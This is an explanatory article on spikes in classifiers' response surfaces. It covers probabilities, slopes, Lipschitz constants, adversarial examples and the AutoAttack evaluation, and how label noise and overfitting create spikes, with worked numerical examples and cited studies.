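# Spikes in a classifier's response surface, and smoothing them with regularisation and robust training

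## How a classifier turns inputs into probabilities

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, photographs into ten kinds of object, or borrowers into likely or unlikely to repay. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and most output a probability for each category along with the verdict. They do this for every possible input, including inputs unlike any of the training examples. A classifier's response surface can be pictured as a landscape in which each input is a place on the map and the probability is the height of the ground. Trained models often have spikes in this surface, where a tiny change in the input changes the probability sharply for no reason related to the task. Researchers have several methods for smoothing out spikes, but they disagree about whether a smoother model must be less accurate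 on ordinary inputs.

### Inputs as points in a space

A classifier does arithmetic, so the input first has to be turned into numbers. Each number is a feature, and together the features give a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a film review by six features: the number of positive words, the number of negative words, whether "no" appears, the number of first- and second-person pronouns, whether there is an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. Their sample review becomes the point (3, 2, 1, 3, 0, 4.19).

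For images, the features are usually the pixel values. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel (Batra's deep learning course, *CS 4803 / 7643*). Each photograph is therefore a point in 3,072 dimensions.

A norm measures the size of a change to an input. Different norms can give different sizes for the same change, so any statement about "small" changes needs to specify the norm. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.01 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image produces a change with an l-infinity size of 0.01 and an l2 size of about 0.55. Adding 0.55 to one colour value of one pixel produces a change with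 about the same l2 size, but its l-infinity size is 0.55. The first change is close to invisible, while the second leaves a discoloured dot.

### From scores to probabilities

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that outputs probabilities. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant, the bias. The total is a raw score z, the logit, which can be any number from minus infinity to plus infinity. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

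p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, each positive word adds 2.5 to the score, called the logit, and each negative word subtracts 5.0. With the other four features and the bias included, the sample review's logit is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a 0.70 probability that the review is positive. The classifier labels the review positive because 0.70 is above 0.5.

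The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An extra unit changes the probability a lot when the logit is near 0, but hardly at all when the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

With more than two classes, the classifier computes one logit per class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. Logits of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of roughly 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all six would not change them.

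A neural network also ends with logits and a softmax. Jurafsky and Martin describe such a network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other. This stacking makes its response surface harder to predict. In plain logistic regression, the logit changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line, whereas a network's logit can rise, fall and rise again.

### The response surface and its slope

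A single feature is enough to show what a response surface looks like. In *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, James and colleagues (2021) predict default from income and card balance, using simulated records of 10,000 credit-card holders, about 3% of whom default in a given month. The online course chapter *Logistic Regression* gives a fit that uses balance alone, with a weight of 0.0055 per dollar and a bias of −10.65. The estimated probability of default is about 0.006 at a balance of $1,000, 0.08 at $1,500, and 0.59 at $2,000. Plotted against balance, the probability forms a stretched S that is flat near 0, climbs through one half at about $1,940, and flattens again near 1.

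That S-shaped curve is the whole response surface of a classifier with one feature. If the feature were income instead, and higher earners defaulted less often, the weight would be negative and the curve would fall as income rose. With income and balance together, the surface is a sheet over a plane. With 3,072 features, the surface can't be drawn, but it still has one height for every point.

The weight determines how steep the S is. With one feature, the classifier's output is p = sigmoid(wx + b), where we take w to be positive. *Simple Logistic Regression*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, gives the slope of this curve at any point as w × p × (1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the steepest slope is w/4. Where p is 0.1 or 0.9, the slope is 0.09w, a little over a third of the maximum.

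The weight w sets the width of the climb. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to a logit of ln(0.1/0.9), which is −2.197, and a probability of 0.9 corresponds to +2.197. The logit rises by 4.39 between them, and it rises by w for every unit of x, so the climb from 0.1 to 0.9 covers a distance of 4.39/w. The bias doesn't affect this distance, because it only slides the curve left or right. The climb is 2.2 units wide when w = 2 and 0.022 units wide when w = 200, where the S-shaped curve looks like a vertical step on a graph of ordinary scale.

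The credit-card curve is gentle by this standard. Its steepest slope is about 0.0014 per dollar, or 14 percentage points per $100, and the climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about $800. The Chicago slides include a curve from real data, which gives the probability that a female horseshoe crab has "satellites" (extra males gathered around her) based on the width of her shell. The weight is 0.497 per centimetre, but how much an extra centimetre changes the probability depends heavily on the starting width. The slope is steepest at 24.85 cm, where it is 0.124 per centimetre, and falls to 0.0064 at 33.5 cm, the width of the largest crab.

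A weight means little without its units, though. Measuring card balances in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes a weight of 0.0055 to 5.5 but leaves the curve the same. Partly for this reason, practitioners often standardise features, rescaling each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On a standardised feature, w = 200 means that the probability goes from 10% to 90% over about 2% of a standard deviation, and few real relationships are that steep.

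### How training sets the weights

Training usually measures the classifier's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The classifier gave the sample review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative, because the correct class then got a probability of only 0.30. The loss is zero only when the probability of the correct class is 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

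Gradient descent then lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of its slope times a setting called the learning rate. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step for a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. The weights and bias start at zero, so the initial probability is 0.5. For cross-entropy, the slope for each weight is the predicted probability minus the correct answer (here 0.5 − 1), times the value of the feature. That gives −1.5 for the weight on positive words, −1.0 for the weight on negative words and −0.5 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new values are 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The review's logit rises from 0 to 0.70, and its probability of being positive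 rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

The step also wrongly raised the weight on negative words, because the one positive review happened to contain two of them. It takes more examples to correct this. In practice, each step averages over a batch of examples, often several hundred. The loss for logistic regression has no local minima apart from the global minimum, so gradient descent is sure to find it, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

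Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, with the inputs held fixed. The slope of the response surface instead describes how the classifier's output changes with the input once the weights are fixed. Plain cross-entropy has no term for this second slope. It depends only on the surface's height at the training points, so two surfaces that agree at those points have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

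In one common situation, a steeper curve gives a lower loss. Suppose every borrower in the training data with a balance above $1,940 defaulted, and every borrower below it repaid. If the curve's midpoint lies in the gap between the two groups, doubling w moves every training probability closer to the right answer and lowers the loss, however large w already is. Gradient descent would keep steepening the curve for as long as it ran.

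### Accuracy, overfitting and regularisation

A low loss on the training data is a poor guide to performance, because a model can achieve it by fitting accidental patterns. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a feature that happens to occur in only one class of the training examples. The model gives that feature a very high weight, whether or not it has anything to do with the class. This is overfitting, where a model fits the training data closely but does poorly on new data. *Class Probability Estimation via Differential Geometric Regularization* (2015) describes overfitting in terms of the response surface, as "small local oscillations" of the class probability.

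To detect overfitting, developers keep part of the data out of training and use it as a test set. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly.

If only 3% of card holders default, a model that predicts "no default" for everyone has a clean accuracy of 97% but is of no use to a lender. A less familiar limit of clean accuracy, and a more important one here, is that it depends only on whether the probability at each test point is above or below one half. Two one-feature classifiers with the same midpoint, one with w = 2 and the other with w = 200, classify every input the same way and so have the same accuracy on any test set, even though the probability changes gradually around the midpoint in the first and almost instantly in the second.

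The general remedy for overfitting is regularisation, which covers any addition to training that favours simpler or smoother functions over a closer fit to the training data. The standard form adds a penalty, multiplied by a strength α, to the loss. At α = 0 the model trains on cross-entropy alone. As α grows, the model fits the training labels less closely in exchange for a lower penalty. Weight decay, the most familiar version, penalises large weights. Developers usually pick α by trying several values on a development set, which they keep separate from the test set so that the choice doesn't bias the final accuracy figure. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) credits smoothness, meaning how a model's output varies with its input, with better generalisation and robustness in classifiers, but also lists reduced model capacity as an effect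 of enforcing it.

### Why jumps matter

A jump in the response surface can give two nearly identical people opposite decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) formally requires that similar individuals get similar probabilities of each outcome, and caps how fast the output may change relative to the difference between them. Jumps also make explanations unstable. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), an automated system refuses a loan and advises the applicant to build up savings of 100 German marks. The paper proves that this type of advice carries no reliable information about the decision function unless it comes with a region of inputs over which it holds. Attackers can also exploit jumps. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term evasion attack for altering an input to a deployed model so that the prediction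 changes but the input stays similar to the original. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes scenarios such as a spam email that passes for an ordinary one and a knife that an airport scanner classifies as an umbrella. It adds that such inputs can exist even for a model that classifies every item in its test set correctly.

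## What a spike is and how it is measured

Some real relationships are steep, so steepness alone does not make a jump in the response surface a fault. A spike is a large change in output probability over a small change of input that the true relation between input and label does not call for. To make this exact, let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to a class at input x. Let q(x) be the true probability, meaning the share of inputs just like x that really belong to the class. Then choose a norm, a distance ε that counts as small, and a height τ that counts as large. The classifier has a spike at x if some input x′ within distance ε of x satisfies both

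|p(x′) − p(x)| ≥ τ and |[p(x′) − p(x)] − [q(x′) − q(x)]| ≥ τ.

The first condition requires a jump, and the second excludes jumps that also occur in the ground truth. The credit-card curve never moves by more than about 1.4 percentage points over $10, so it has no spike at ε = $10 and τ = 0.5.

This definition depends on q, which nobody knows for photographs or emails. Researchers usually assume instead that a small enough change to a real input does not alter its true label, so any large jump nearby is a spike. This assumption is safe for an invisible shift in the brightness of a cat photograph, but less safe for a table of personal data, where a small change in one column may cross a legal limit and change the true label.

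### Four hard cases

Suppose a model predicts from a person's age whether they may buy alcohol, in a country where the legal age is 18. The true probability jumps from 0 to 1 on the eighteenth birthday. A model that jumps on the same day has no spike, even if its curve is vertical, but a model that jumps at seventeen and a half does. A smooth model with a weight of 2 per year and its midpoint at 18 has no spike either, but its slope is too small, so it gives a 17-year-old a 12% chance of being allowed to buy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training networks of limited slope, makes the general point that a model with a tight enough limit on its slope cannot fit sharp transitions in the true probabilities and will be under-confident there.

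A class boundary can also be steep and correct where no law fixes it. Suppose one species of beetle never grows beyond 10 mm and a similar species is never shorter than 12 mm. A model whose prediction switches abruptly from one species to the other at 11 mm is always right, and no real beetle is less than 1 mm from the jump. If training had put the jump at 10.05 mm instead, accuracy would still be perfect, but a measuring error of 0.1 mm could cause the model to misclassify a 10 mm beetle. Both models are equally steep, but only the second has a spike at ε = 0.1 mm, because its jump lies within that distance of real inputs.

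Suppose a model classifies a photograph and almost all nearby inputs correctly, but its output is badly wrong in one tiny ball near the photograph. This is a spike, because the definition requires only one bad x′. However, it may be practically impossible to find. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball with a tenth of another's radius has 10^−3072 of its volume, so random sampling from the larger ball will effectively never land in the smaller one. A search that follows the gradient may also miss the spike if the surface around it is flat.

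A spam filter that outputs 0.9 for every email, when 60% of emails are spam, is badly calibrated because its probabilities don't match how often it is right. But it has no spikes, since its output never changes. A well-calibrated model can have spikes, because calibration is averaged over the inputs that occur, and the spikes can lie right beside those inputs.

### Slopes, Lipschitz constants and margins

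The natural way to look for jumps is to measure slope. The gradient of a single output with respect to the input lists the slope for each feature and points in the direction of steepest increase. A ten-class model has ten such gradients, which form the rows of the input Jacobian J(x). For CIFAR-10, J(x) is a 10 × 3,072 matrix. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the outputs change by approximately J(x)δ. For a given length of δ, this predicted change is largest when δ points along the leading singular direction of J(x).

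A Jacobian describes the surface at only one point. In the one-feature classifier with w = 200 and its midpoint at x = 0, the logit at x = −0.1 is −20 and the slope of the probability is about 0.0000004, so the surface looks flat there. Yet the probability reaches 0.9 only 0.111 further on. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, adds a second term to the prediction of nearby values, but it also comes from a single point. It doesn't help with the logits of a network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input unchanged. Those logits are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero within each piece and their slope changes only at the boundaries between pieces.

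The Lipschitz constant instead covers a whole region. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, either everywhere (the global constant) or near one input (a local constant). In the one-feature classifier, the global constant is w for the logit and w/4 for the probability, which is the probability's steepest slope.

The Lipschitz constant is much harder to compute for a deep network. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note that exact computation is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. A faster alternative is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the result can be far too high. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave the input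 unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Xu and Sivaranjani compute tighter local bounds, which approach the size of the Jacobian as the region shrinks to a point.

Even an exact global Lipschitz constant would not identify spikes. It reflects the steepest slope anywhere, including where no real input occurs, and a genuine age limit raises it as much as a spurious jump does. It also has to be calculated for the logits or probabilities. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks of limited slope, that a classifier's predicted label has no Lipschitz constant unless it is the same for every input, because the label changes abruptly at every class boundary.

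The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the model is right and zero on the boundary. A large margin does not show that an input is safe unless the slope is also known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer image network. At the image, the margin is 10.2, so the model gives the correct class odds of about 27,000 to 1 against the next most likely class. The margin falls to 0 within an l2 distance of about 0.07.

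If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.07 equals changing each of the 3,072 values by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Over that distance, the probability of the correct class drops from more than 0.999 to at most 0.5, which is a spike for any reasonable choice of ε and τ. For comparison, Brau and colleagues plot a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its margin falls slowly, and its prediction provably cannot change within about 0.24 of the same image. This single image was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such drops are.

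### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Researchers mostly measure how common spikes are by counting changes of label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an input that the model classifies correctly. They define an adversarial example as any permitted input within distance ε of it that the model puts in a different class. An image is permitted if its pixel values stay in their normal range.

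Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change up to size ε. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. For larger ε, nobody can compute it exactly for big networks, so evaluators attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. An attack may miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

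Robust accuracy and spikes are related but different. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 over a tiny distance is a spike, but in a two-class problem it changes no label and so doesn't affect robust accuracy. Conversely, an input with a probability of 0.52 may be on a gentle slope just above the boundary, where a small push changes its label even though there is no spike. The two one-feature classifiers with w = 2 and w = 200 have the same midpoint and clean accuracy, and they also have the same robust accuracy at every ε.

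### Why a temperature moves no boundary

This difference matters because developers can very easily make a response surface look smooth by dividing all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They often do this after training to correct over-confidence, choosing T on data kept out of training.

The six logits from the previous section, 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, give the fifth class a probability of 0.74. Dividing them by T = 10 reduces the fifth logit to 0.32 and its probability to 0.21, while the other five probabilities lie between 0.13 and 0.18. The surface is now much flatter. But dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so every input keeps its class and no boundary moves.

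The margin and the Lipschitz constant lead to the same conclusion. If the logits have an l2 Lipschitz constant of L, the margin M can shrink by at most √2 × L per unit of distance, so the nearest boundary is at least M/(√2 × L) away. This guaranteed distance is called a certified radius. Dividing the logits by T changes the margin to M/T and the constant to L/T, so T cancels and the certified radius stays the same. In the example, the margin drops from 2.0 to 0.2. If L was 10, it drops to 1, and the certified radius is 0.14 in both cases. Chiron and colleagues conclude that temperature can calibrate a model but cannot make it more robust.

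With T = 100, the ResNet-56 above would have no large jump in its probabilities, but its predicted label would still flip at a distance of 0.07. A low slope in the probabilities is therefore weak evidence on its own and needs to be reported with a measure that rescaling can't affect, such as the distance to the nearest boundary or robust accuracy.

Rescaling in the other direction is more dangerous because it can make a model look more robust than it is. When the logits are very large, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The model had a clean accuracy of 81.3%, and their attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered it only to 79.7%, which suggests a very robust model. Their full set of attacks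 lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make a gradient attack's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

### Why random changes miss what a directed search finds

A simple check for spikes is to vary one feature, hold the rest fixed and plot the output. This works for a model with two or three features but fails for one with thousands. For example, in a linear classifier with 3,072 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing one feature by 0.01 moves the logit by only 0.001, so every single-feature plot would look flat. But if every feature moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit, the logit rises by 3.07, enough to take a probability from 0.18 to 0.82.

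Random noise does little better. If each feature moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.06. When n is large, a random direction in n dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Only about 1/√n of a random step's length, or 1/55 for CIFAR-10, is toward or away from a given flat boundary.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for this case. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, and the noise comes from a ball of radius δ, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary is at most

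½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and noise five times as large as the distance to the boundary, this is about 3 in 10^28. At ten times the distance it is about 1 in 10 million.

They then compared random and directed changes on real networks. They trained a separate small network for each pair of classes in three image collections: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The attack computed the gradient of the loss at each image and tried 256 step lengths in that direction, up to an l2 size of 5, to find the shortest that changed the label. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each image whose label the attack had changed, drawing them from balls with 2, 5 and 10 times the radius of the successful attack. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images, they used two pretrained networks. The table gives the results on unseen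 images, as medians over pairs of classes for the first three collections. The noise columns give the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes altered the label.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Flipped by attack | Flipped by noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
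| GTSRB | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Successful attacks on CIFAR-10 were small, with an average l2 size that ranged from 0.35 (cats against dogs) to 1.47 (cars against horses). Noise of twice that size almost never changed a label in 2,000 attempts.

The figures for larger noise are low but still far above the flat-boundary bound. This is probably because real boundaries curve, and because the attack searched in only one direction, so the true nearest boundary was often closer than the attack size used to scale the noise. The experiment therefore supports the general claim better than it supports the formula. The effect is also stronger on ImageNet, where images have 150,528 dimensions, as the theory predicts.

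A gap between the classes hides a classifier's vulnerability to attack when it is tested with random noise. Sutton and colleagues show that if two classes touch, random noise changes a fixed share of labels however many dimensions there are. In high dimensions most points then lie extremely close to the boundary, so the small part of the noise that points toward it is enough to move them across. With a modest gap, random noise no longer moves points across the boundary, but an attack still can easily.

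Sutton and colleagues describe a classifier with such spikes as probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable. Which property matters depends on where the changes to the input come from. Testing with camera-like noise is appropriate if the concern is a noisy camera, but a noise test is falsely reassuring if someone may choose the input to get a particular result. They also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training, and found that this did little to reduce the success of attacks and lowered accuracy considerably.

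### AutoAttack

Most directed searches are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves the input a step in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls it back if it has gone further than ε from the original. It repeats this, typically for tens or hundreds of steps. The outcome depends on the step size, the loss function and how long the tester keeps searching. Developers testing their own defence have little incentive to make the attack strong.

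Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that rescaling the logits has no effect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
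- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes to the input, keeping those that help.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using different attacks matters because a defence can stop one completely and fail against another. On one CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.5%, while the attack using a loss unaffected by rescaling reduced it to zero.

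Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for the other it differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models. Robust accuracy for one model that classifies handwritten digits fell from a reported 64% to zero.

AutoAttack is still the standard robustness test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool used by RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. But Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum, and a model that withstands it may still fail against an attack designed for that model.

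A small experiment suggests that simpler properties of the surface may not be able to replace this search. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 images per model. The rise in the loss and the steadiness of the gradient's direction were similar in two models with substantially different robust accuracy. The number of steps before the label changed separated the models better, but measuring it requires running the attack.

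### How far a slope can be trusted

Attacks, slope penalties and many explanation methods rely on the Jacobian's linear prediction being roughly right for small changes. In *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026), Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues measured how small the changes have to be. They studied image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a final layer can use for classification. The main experiments tested seven trained encoders of different designs on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 2,048 random directions per image and changes of 17 sizes.

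They report the size of a change to an image in gray levels, where one gray level is a typical change of one step per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. For each image they looked for the smallest change at which the linear prediction fails. They counted it as failing when the embedding's average squared movement differed from the prediction by more than about 10%, or when the direction of movement no longer matched closely enough.

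The median distance at which the prediction failed was between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels, depending on the encoder. Storing an image with whole-number pixel values already introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 gray levels, so for most encoders the prediction typically fails within the rounding error of the image file.

The Jacobian overestimates how far the embedding moves along the leading singular direction and, at first, underestimates how far it moves along random directions. It predicts 130 to 220 times as much movement along the leading direction as along a random one. The actual movement along the leading direction falls short from the start, and at about one gray level its squared length is at most 3.2% of the prediction. Along random directions, the squared movement peaks at between 1.3 and 8 times the prediction, then drops below it at larger distances.

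Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured a series of ResNet-50 networks that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on the worst small change to each example that a search can find. As the permitted l2 change grew from 0.03 to 5, the mean squared slope shrank by a factor of about 1,700, or about 41 in ordinary slope. The range over which the linear prediction holds stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, so the surface did not become straighter as it became less steep.

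The result differs somewhat for training against l-infinity changes. The range grew from 0.23 gray levels to between 0.38 and 0.46 when training allowed changes of up to 4 gray levels per pixel value, but fell to 0.09 when it allowed up to 8. In every case the range stayed well below the size of the changes the network was trained to resist. A low slope at the training points therefore does not guarantee a low slope a little way off, even in a robustly trained network.

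These measurements concern embeddings, not class probabilities. An embedding can move a long way in directions that the final layer ignores, so a short linear range is not itself a spike. The study also tested class labels using DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear, steps just past the nearest predicted boundary, and repeats until the label changes. If the linear prediction were right, the first step would always succeed. Across four ImageNet classifiers, it succeeded for 8.5% to 39.4% of images. The typical first step was only 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels long, but on most images that was too far for the linear prediction to hold. DeepFool typically needed one step when the first stayed within the linear range, and three or four when the first was more than ten times that range.

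## Spikes from fitting wrong labels

Most large datasets contain some wrong labels, called label noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found several mislabelled examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Large networks trained for long enough usually interpolate their training data, which means they fit every label, including the wrong ones. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to change its output at that point and change it back nearby. If correctly labelled points lie close by, both changes must be sharp.

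### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every input truly belongs to class A. The training set has 1,000 random points, of which 50 are mislabelled B. The nearest neighbour of a mislabelled point is typically about 0.0005 away and almost always has the correct label. If the model gives every training label a probability of at least 0.9, its probability of A has to fall from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1 over that distance. That takes an average slope of at least 1,600 per unit, although the true probability of A is 1 everywhere.

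Suppose the trained model has a spike 0.0002 wide around each wrong label and is right everywhere else. The 50 spikes cover 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01 of the line, so clean accuracy is 99%. But the spikes are spread out, and the chance that a random input has no wrong label within 0.02 on either side is only about (1 − 0.04)^50, or 0.13. About 87% of inputs therefore lie within 0.02 of a spike, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 is about 13%.

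A one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, produces a spike about 0.001 wide around each wrong label and has a clean accuracy of about 95%. Narrowing the spikes to 0.0002 raises clean accuracy by four percentage points but robust accuracy by less than one, because an attacker needs only one misclassified point within reach.

### Spiked-smooth classifiers

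Some successful methods seem to produce narrow spikes of this kind. AdaBoost and random forests both combine the votes of many decision trees, which classify an input using a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. Both methods can fit every training label and still predict new data well. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) conjecture that both methods succeed because they interpolate very locally. The paper calls the resulting classifier "spiked-smooth" because it adapts to wrong labels in tiny regions, while averaging over many trees keeps it smooth elsewhere.

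They illustrate this with 20 training points on a 20 by 20 grid, one in each row and column. Every location has the same 75% chance of a positive label, so the best rule is to predict "positive" everywhere, but 5 of the 20 points happen to be negative. A classifier that predicts "negative" only in the cells of those 5 points departs from the best rule in 5 of the 400 cells, or 1.25% of the square. A classifier that uses only one of the two features has to predict "negative" in the whole column of each negative point, so it departs from the best rule in 25% of the square. With n points on an n by n grid and the same share of negatives, the 1.25% becomes 0.25/n. With enough points, a classifier can therefore fit every label and still be arbitrarily close to the best rule.

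In a simulation with 400 points, 80 of them negative, one-nearest-neighbour agreed with the best rule on 79% of the square, AdaBoost on 87% and a random forest on 94%. Individual trees in the forest formed long thin strips around the negative points. The strips differed from tree to tree, so the majority vote removed most of their area.

Wyner and colleagues describe this as robustness to noise, which is correct when robustness is measured by clean accuracy. They did not test small changes to the input. If the forest fits all 80 negative labels, about 45% of the square lies within 0.05 of a point where it predicts "negative".

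Narrow spikes are harmless to clean accuracy only if something else in the model captures the real pattern. Peters and Schuld (2022) show this with sums of waves in *Generalization despite overfitting in quantum machine learning models*. When the data are pure noise around zero, adding high-frequency waves lets the curve stay near zero and jump only at the training points, so its average error falls. When the data follow a wave without noise, adding them pulls the curve towards zero between the training points, so its average error rises.

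### When overfitting leaves average error low

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels and still comes close to the best possible average error on new data. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) studies when this can happen if the number of dimensions stays fixed as the data grow. Its results are about regression, where the model predicts a number and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. It concentrates on kernel methods, which predict by adding up bumps centred on the training points.

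Their main negative theorem makes three assumptions about the setting:

- The inputs fill a bounded region, with a density that has positive lower and finite upper limits.
- The labels equal a smooth function plus Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- The kernel's norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order s, where s lies between d/2 and 3d/4 in d dimensions.

Suppose a function's training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction, and its norm is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest norm among functions that fit every label exactly. For large enough datasets, the average error of any such function almost certainly exceeds the best possible by at least a fixed multiple of σ², so more data does not remove the excess.

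The proof idea resembles the worked example. To get below the noise level, the function has to fit the noise at a fixed fraction of the n training points. If its derivatives are moderate, each of these errors spreads over a volume of about 1/n. The number of errors is proportional to n, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows.

In fixed dimension, an overfitted function therefore needs larger derivatives, and so spikes, to have low average error. Haas and colleagues show that these can be enough. They add a low, very narrow bump to a smooth kernel and make the bump's width shrink faster than the gaps between training points do. The resulting function fits every label but behaves like a smooth, regularised fit almost everywhere. With suitable settings, its average error falls at nearly the best possible rate.

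Haas and colleagues also apply this to neural networks. Infinitely wide ReLU networks behave like kernel methods of the first kind, so they do not overfit benignly in fixed dimension. Adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the ReLU function lets them do so. In an experiment, a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden units and the added sine wave fitted all 15 noisy points on a circle and came close to the best possible test error. An ordinary ReLU network fitted the points too smoothly and had a higher test error. When the researchers removed the sine wave from the trained network and kept its weights, the spikes disappeared and the underlying trend remained.

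The theorem does not transfer directly to classification. A classifier can predict the right label even when its probabilities are far off, so benign overfitting is more common there, as Haas and colleagues note. The geometric part still applies. To fit a wrong label, a classifier must change its predicted class at that point, and the smaller the region where the class changes, the less clean accuracy falls. For a given change in probability, a smaller region also means a steeper slope.

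In high dimensions, a model can fit noise without narrow bumps. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, analyse linear regression with many more features than training points, using the smallest weights that fit every label. Under conditions that make overfitting benign, and with noise that is not too weak, the ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows, but the error under a worst-case change to the input of fixed l2 length goes to infinity, even though the true function has a limited slope.

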